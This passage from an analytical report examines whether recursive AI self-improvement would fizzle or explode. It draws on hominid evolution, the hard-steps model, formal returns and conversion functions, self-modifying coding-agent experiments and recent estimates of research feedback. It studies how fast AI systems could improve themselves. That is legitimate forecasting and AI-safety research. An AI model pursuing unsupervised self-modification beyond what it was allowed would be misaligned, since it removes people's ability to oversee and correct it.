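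Engineers could avoid much of the work that natural selection did. Much of that selection was for traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Selection also often worked against intelligence, because brains need food and take time to grow. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding these inefficiencies would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. But organisms evolved in the real world, while engineers may need extra computation to simulate an environment.

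Yudkowsky's limit is therefore plausible but not guaranteed. Natural selection searched blindly, but it ran an enormous number of trials. Engineers should do better with far fewer trials when foresight helps, though they may also need many when nobody can predict which changes will work. For example, chemists often improve enzymes by mutating them at random and keeping the best.

### Only successful planets have anyone to ask

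Christiano and Yudkowsky both reason from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider a world where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence, and another where only one in 10^1000 does. In both worlds, every civilization would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

Philosophers disagree about what to infer in such a case. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours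 hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve, rather than hard, by 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that almost no biological evidence could outweigh this, which some people will find objectionable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, if only intelligent beings count as possible observers, the fact that humans evolved supports neither view. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that observers would not necessarily find.

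Abilities that evolved more than once are one source of evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from apes. Observers would find intelligence in their own ancestry however hard it was to evolve, but they didn't have to find it in octopuses too, so these abilities were probably not extraordinarily hard to evolve from that worm-like ancestor.

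In slides on the same subject, Shulman leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. The step from chimpanzee, crow or octopus intelligence to human intelligence may be very hard. Or the worm-like ancestor that all these animals share may, by great luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

The last possibility directly affects the shape of the returns curve. Suppose that on nearly all planets the first nervous systems give steeply falling returns, and animals never become more intelligent than fish. On one planet in a billion they give steady returns, and intelligence evolves. Anyone able to study fossils would live on one of these rare planets, and so would find steady returns. Engineers who started with a different architecture might get the falling returns that are normal elsewhere, although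 they could try to copy the evolved one from a living brain.

### Lockpickers and hard steps

The timing of events offers further evidence, but the timing of a successful attempt may not show how hard each step was, as in Yudkowsky's lockpicker example. In a simpler version with two locks, lock A takes 0 to 200 hours to open and lock B takes 0 to 20, with every time in each range equally likely. A lockpicker has two hours to open both.

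The chance that A opens in any particular six-minute period is 1 in 2,000, and for B it is 1 in 200. So the chance that A takes between 1.5 and 1.6 hours and B takes between 0.4 and 0.5 is 1 in 400,000. It is equally likely that B takes the longer time and A the shorter. Among people who open both in time, each lock therefore takes 40 minutes on average, with 40 minutes left over, although A is ten times as hard. If A were a hundred times as hard as B, fewer people would succeed, but their average times would not change.

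Shulman and Bostrom quote a larger example from Hanson, with five locks and a limit of one hour. On average the locks would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. In one successful attempt, they took about 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. We can pick out the two easy locks from these times, but we can't tell which of the other three is the hardest.

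In the evolution of intelligence, a "hard step" is a necessary change that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the model in 1983. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) explains that if there are n such steps, the planets that complete them all do so, on average, after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, which is roughly four-fifths of the way through if Earth stays habitable for 5.7 billion years in all. That timing fits four hard steps best, and many more than four are unlikely. With seven steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21% of the successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did.

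On this estimate, hard steps tend to be more than a billion years apart. Yudkowsky thinks the hominid interval is too short to contain one, and that even the roughly fifty million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans are probably too short. To check this, this report uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance that a particular hard step took no longer than a given time, with four such steps in 5.7 billion years.

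| Time since the step first became possible | Chance that a hard step took no longer |
|---|---|
| 6 million years | 0.4% |
| 50 million years | 3.5% |
| 500 million years | 31% |

The first row supports Yudkowsky only if the wait began when hominids separated from chimpanzees, and it may have begun much earlier. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. He counts the combination of traits that separates humans from their close relatives as an unlikely step. Carter's original list of candidate steps also included a final breakthrough in the development of the brain, and its only other candidate was the genetic code.

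Shulman and Bostrom make the safer claim that at most one hard step has happened since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. A second would have had to follow the first within six million years, and the 0.4% applies to that case. One hard step could have happened in that time, because a lucky event near the end of a long wait takes no time itself.

If hominids got past the ability of an ape through a rare lucky step, the hominid record leaves out most of the design effort. For example, if a thousand species reached that ability and each had six million years to take the next step, but only one took it, the search would have taken six billion species-years, of which the successful lineage would show only six million. Steady brain growth afterwards could still be a fair record of returns, since a single lucky step cannot account for two million years of gradual change.

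Engineers can easily build some things that are hard for natural selection to produce, such as wheels, so a step that was hard for selection need not be hard for them. Yudkowsky argues that even a problem selection took 10^100 tries to solve can't be very hard in absolute terms, and engineers can study living brains. He thought a hidden hard step would most likely appear as a barrier below the level of a mouse, where many different AI projects would all get stuck. Programs have since learned to write software and prove theorems, which is far beyond what a mouse can do, though they didn't get there by the route that animals took.

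### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether the model is needed. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the Sun's lifetime, so it would be a strange coincidence for humans to take about that long to appear. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and humans, and became suitable for each in turn over billions of years. Humans would then have appeared late because the conditions they need came late, and no step need have been improbable.

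All eight published lists that Mills and colleagues compare include *Homo sapiens* as a hard step. A common reason for calling a step hard is that it happened only once, but this is weak evidence in the human case. Other hominids have died out, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to dominate a planet with technology may prevent another from evolving. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have disproved it.

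If they are right, luck has distorted the record less, but elapsed time becomes a worse measure of effort for the early history of life, because a billion years spent waiting for oxygen should not be counted as design work. Good's assumption that a stage which took evolution longer must be harder for engineers would fail for any stage delayed in this way.

Watson defends the model but adds similar delays to it. He estimates that earlier steps set off changes in the atmosphere and oceans that took about 1.5 billion years in total, during which the next step could not happen. If there are n hard steps, the delays total D and the planet is habitable for a period T, the last step happens on average at (nT + D)/(n + 1). For an Earth habitable for 5.7 billion years, the delays reduce the best estimate from four hard steps to between two and three. One is the appearance of humans, and his candidates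 for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells.

Astronomers may be able to test part of this by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Watson expects them to find almost no oxygen produced by life, while under a model without hard steps it should be common on planets where life has had enough time. But oxygen-producing photosynthesis appeared more than two billion years before the first hominids, so even finding such oxygen on many planets would not show whether the step from ape to human was hard.

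## What else is needed to predict self-improvement from the record?

Even if the hominid record gave a perfect returns curve, undistorted by luck and as true for engineers as for natural selection, it would describe only half of a self-improving system. The returns curve, I = f(W), gives the capability I that results from cumulative design effort W. Predicting self-improvement also requires a *conversion function*, dW/dt = g(I), which gives the design effort per unit of time that a given level of capability supplies. Fossils contain no evidence about g, because no hominid ever worked on the design of its own brain.

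Suppose a father gives his two daughters a reading lesson every day, and they learn equally fast. When the lessons stop, one girl reads for three hours a day and the other never opens a book. He can't tell from a chart of their progress during the lessons which of them will read better a year later.

### One returns curve with four conversion functions

With the logarithmic curve used to predict a fizzle, the outcome depends heavily on g. In this report's illustration, capability is I = 1 + ln W, and every version starts with W = 1 and one unit of effort per unit of time.

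| Effort per unit of time | Capability at t = 0.9 | Capability at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| constant, from outside | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| g = I | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| g = e^(I − 1) | 1.9 | 11 |
| g = e^(2(I − 1)) | 3.3 | already infinite at t = 1 |

When effort is proportional to capability, the loop adds very little. When effort grows exponentially with capability, as in the third row, capability rises in a straight line. Each step takes about 2.7 times as much effort as the one before, but the machine also works 2.7 times as fast. In the last row, it works 7.4 times as fast after each step, so each step takes less time than the one before.

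So the prediction of a fizzle depends on an assumption about g as well as on falling returns. Yudkowsky's formula for the fizzle, log(w + log(w)), adds the machine's improvement directly to its work, as if one unit of capability always supplied one unit of effort. Someone could accept the logarithmic curve and still expect an explosion if they think a slightly better designer gets far more done.

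### Why "linear returns" predicts nothing

Whether the required effort grows exponentially with capability depends partly on how we measure capability. In the usual chess rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose each tenfold increase in design effort adds 400 points to a chess program's rating. The rating then grows logarithmically with effort, while the program's odds against a fixed opponent grow linearly, because ten times the effort brings ten times the odds.

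The choice of scale doesn't affect the loop itself. Combining the two functions gives dW/dt = g(f(W)), in which capability no longer appears. If we replace the scale I with J = φ(I), where φ is any function that preserves the ranking of machines by capability, the new returns curve is φ(f(W)). The new conversion function is g(φ⁻¹(J)), because it has to turn J back into I before applying g. Combining the new functions gives g(φ⁻¹(φ(f(W)))), which equals g(f(W)) because φ⁻¹ undoes φ. Effort therefore accumulates as before, and the machine reaches any particular design on the same date.

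The table describes one loop on three scales. In each row, the accumulated effort grows from 1 to 36 by t = 10.

| Scale | Returns curve | Conversion function | Composite g(f(W)) | Capability at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ln W | e^(I/2) | √W | 3.6 |
| J = e^I | W | √J | √W | 36 |
| K = e^(I/2) | √W | K | √W | 6 |

We could correctly call the returns logarithmic, linear or square-root. Any returns curve that always rises becomes a straight line if we choose φ = f⁻¹, and the forecast then depends entirely on g.

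The values of a in earlier sections led to forecasts only because the simple loop set g(I) = I. With brain volume as the scale, this assumes that a brain twice as large would do exactly twice as much work on designing brains. Nobody has evidence for that, and the same assumption on another scale would give a different forecast.

To predict what a loop will do, we need to know how steeply the composite rises. If the composite is proportional to W^p, accumulated effort grows more slowly than exponentially when p is below 1, exponentially when p is 1, and faster than exponentially when p is above 1. If I = W^a and g = I^b, then p is a times b, so we cannot estimate p from a alone.

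The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, avoids part of this problem with his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a machine's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design. The thesis describes the whole loop rather than f alone, but whether two increases are equal still depends on the scale. If the designer improves from 100 to 110 and its design from 120 to 132, both gain 10%, but the designer gains 10 points and the design gains 12.

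### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck at a bottleneck or to get past it and improve rapidly. He thinks anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, because the self-improvement loop amplifies small differences.

A threshold in g is the clearest case for this claim. An AI that can tidy up code but can't do research contributes almost nothing to designing its successor. Yudkowsky expects a sudden change when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a textbook on it.

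The claim is exactly right if I = W and an AI supplies no effort until its capability reaches 10, and I − 10 units a year after that. Left to itself, an AI at 9 then stays at 9 forever, while an AI at 11 reaches 12.7 after a year and about 22,000 after ten.

But human researchers also improve AIs. If they supply one unit of effort a year, they bring the AI from 0 to 10 in ten years, however little it helps. The bottleneck then only slows progress for a time, and what follows depends on both functions. The table, again this report's own, starts when the AI reaches the threshold and assumes that the researchers keep working.

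| Returns curve | AI's effort above the threshold | Capability ten years later | With human effort alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = W | I − 10 | about 22,000 | 20 |
| I = W | (I − 10)/50 | 21.1 | 20 |
| I = √W | I − 10 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

Only the first row shows a breakthrough. In the second, the AI's contribution also compounds, but so slowly that after a decade the total gain is 11% larger than what people would have achieved alone. In the third, progress speeds up from 0.05 a year towards a limit of 0.5, and getting from 10 to 20 takes 63 years instead of 300.

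These intermediate outcomes don't need a finely balanced law of returns. Changing the fiftieth to a fortieth, or the square root to a cube root, would still give gradual progress. Yudkowsky's best reply is that a doubling time could be anything from seconds to millennia, and only a narrow part of that range would seem gradual to people. That would be persuasive if the rate were picked at random, but people do the early work, build the chips and run the experiments. An AI's contribution therefore starts out tied to a human pace, though that may change.

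### Programs that modify themselves

Researchers can now measure some of g by letting AI systems work on AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its attempts at a coding test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

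After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. This resembles hominid evolution, where natural selection improved hominids without itself improving. The agents improved in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying version continued to improve. Both versions started from the same agent, so the comparison shows what the self-modification loop added. No such comparison is possible for hominid evolution, which happened only once and without a loop.

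The loop was small, however. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, and neither did the rules for adding agents to the archive and choosing parents from it. The agents improved their tools and methods, learning to edit particular lines rather than replace whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. These improvements also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5% and the original agent 19.0%. But most of the system's intelligence was in the language model, which was part of the protected level.

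The experiment also assumes that an agent with a better test score is better at improving itself. A test score measures capability, so this assumes the shape of g. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by "clade-level metaproductivity". A clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. The measure is meant to capture how much improvement an agent leads to, which is closer to g than the agent's own score. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications, so less of the designer is in the protected level.

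Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) contributes to its own improvement less directly. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and draws on the best programs for its next proposals. One of its discoveries made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Later versions of AlphaEvolve can run on later Gemini models, so it helped to build its own successor. But people still designed the search and the scoring, and the saving in training time was small.

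### What r measures

Coding agents are only part of AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software again. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

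Eth and Davidson's parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. In this report's notation, efficiency is I = W^r, so r is the exponent of a returns curve. For g, they assume that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so effort is proportional to I. The composite is therefore W^r, which makes r the exponent of the whole loop as well. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Unlike the values of a for hominids, r comes with a definite unit of capability and a reason to think that effort is proportional to capability measured in that unit.

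If efficiency and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add other quantities, such as how far software is from its limits and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. But they say both studies draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the two aren't independent evidence.

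More recent estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect several figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for how much less computing a given result takes each year as algorithms improve. They assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. The last column is this report's calculation from that assumption.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in efficiency | Implied r |
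|---|---|---|
| initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| all stages of building a model | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| all stages, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The difference between small and large models makes these figures hard to apply to a fixed supply of chips. Some of the best new methods help mainly when developers also have more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available computing power. In that case, the historical figures would overstate what AI researchers could achieve on the chips they already have.

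### Does the present loop sustain itself?

Eth and Davidson ask about a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop is strong enough if the product is above 1.

The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r and which Cunningham and colleagues set at about 1. The second is the capability gained from more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Models have gained about 6.5 points each time the computing behind them grew 2.7-fold, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency has the same effect. On this scale, AI's returns curve is logarithmic, the shape that is supposed to lead to a fizzle.

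The third quantity, which describes g, is how much research effort each extra point of capability adds. If each point multiplies research effort by the same factor, g is exponential, and the loop can sustain itself despite the logarithmic curve. Given the other two values, each point would need to raise research effort by about 15% for that to happen.

For a rough estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. By this report's arithmetic, that gives the loop a little under 60% of the strength it needs. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would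 have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but that it appears to be getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future. They also note that using another capability index would not change the conclusion, because the product of the second and third quantities is the same on any scale.

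The most uncertain part is g, the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress. In July, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published comments from two of the researchers who did the work. They singled out this effect, called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Better data on AI use won't be enough to predict self-improvement. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart doesn't show how much faster researchers' work goes as a result.

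Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose half the computing needed to train a model goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Making the first process a thousand times as efficient would cut the total computing needed by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which end when the unimproved part limits further progress. Shortages of data or of computing for experiments could have the same effect. However, more capable AI also brings in money that pays for more chips, and their estimate leaves out this loop.

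*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number, similar to the k of a nuclear pile. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement feeds back, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change this number. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that self-improvement has become self-sustaining, and progress may still look ordinary when it first does.

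The time between generations also limits the speed. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, Burtsev's formula implies that its effects can't double in less than about ten months, however much effort people add. Several laboratories may also form a loop together that none of them has alone. If each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 by itself and gains 0.25 from each of the other two, the group's number is 1.1.

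Burtsev's simulations show that we can predict little from the returns curve without g. In one set, progress gets harder in the same way in every run, and only the strength of the feedback changes. The time from the capability level he labels AGI (human-level AI) to the one he labels ASI (far superhuman AI) is 53 years with the weakest feedback and less than six months with the strongest. He chose these strengths to illustrate the range, because nobody has measured the real strength.

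### How this compares with the hominid record

The evidence from AI research is poor by the standards of most sciences. It covers a few years, relies partly on engineers' opinions of their own productivity, and leaves out data that companies keep private. But it concerns the process people want to predict, and it includes both halves of the loop. The estimates of r above run from 0.4 to 2.1, too wide a range to show whether a fully automated loop would explode. For the brain, the estimate of a moved from 0.5 to 10 depending only on how credit was divided with culture, and there is no measurement of g to combine with it.

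AI companies could also narrow the uncertainty quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the companies publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour. They also propose randomized trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

Unlike AI research so far, the hominid record covers a rise from the abilities of an ape to those of a human in a single kind of mind. If returns to design effort nearly vanished somewhere in that range, a few years of data on language models might not reveal it. The fossils give some reason to doubt that they do, at least for brains under natural selection. But the fossils don't affect Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure, because it describes how much an improved AI helps its designers.
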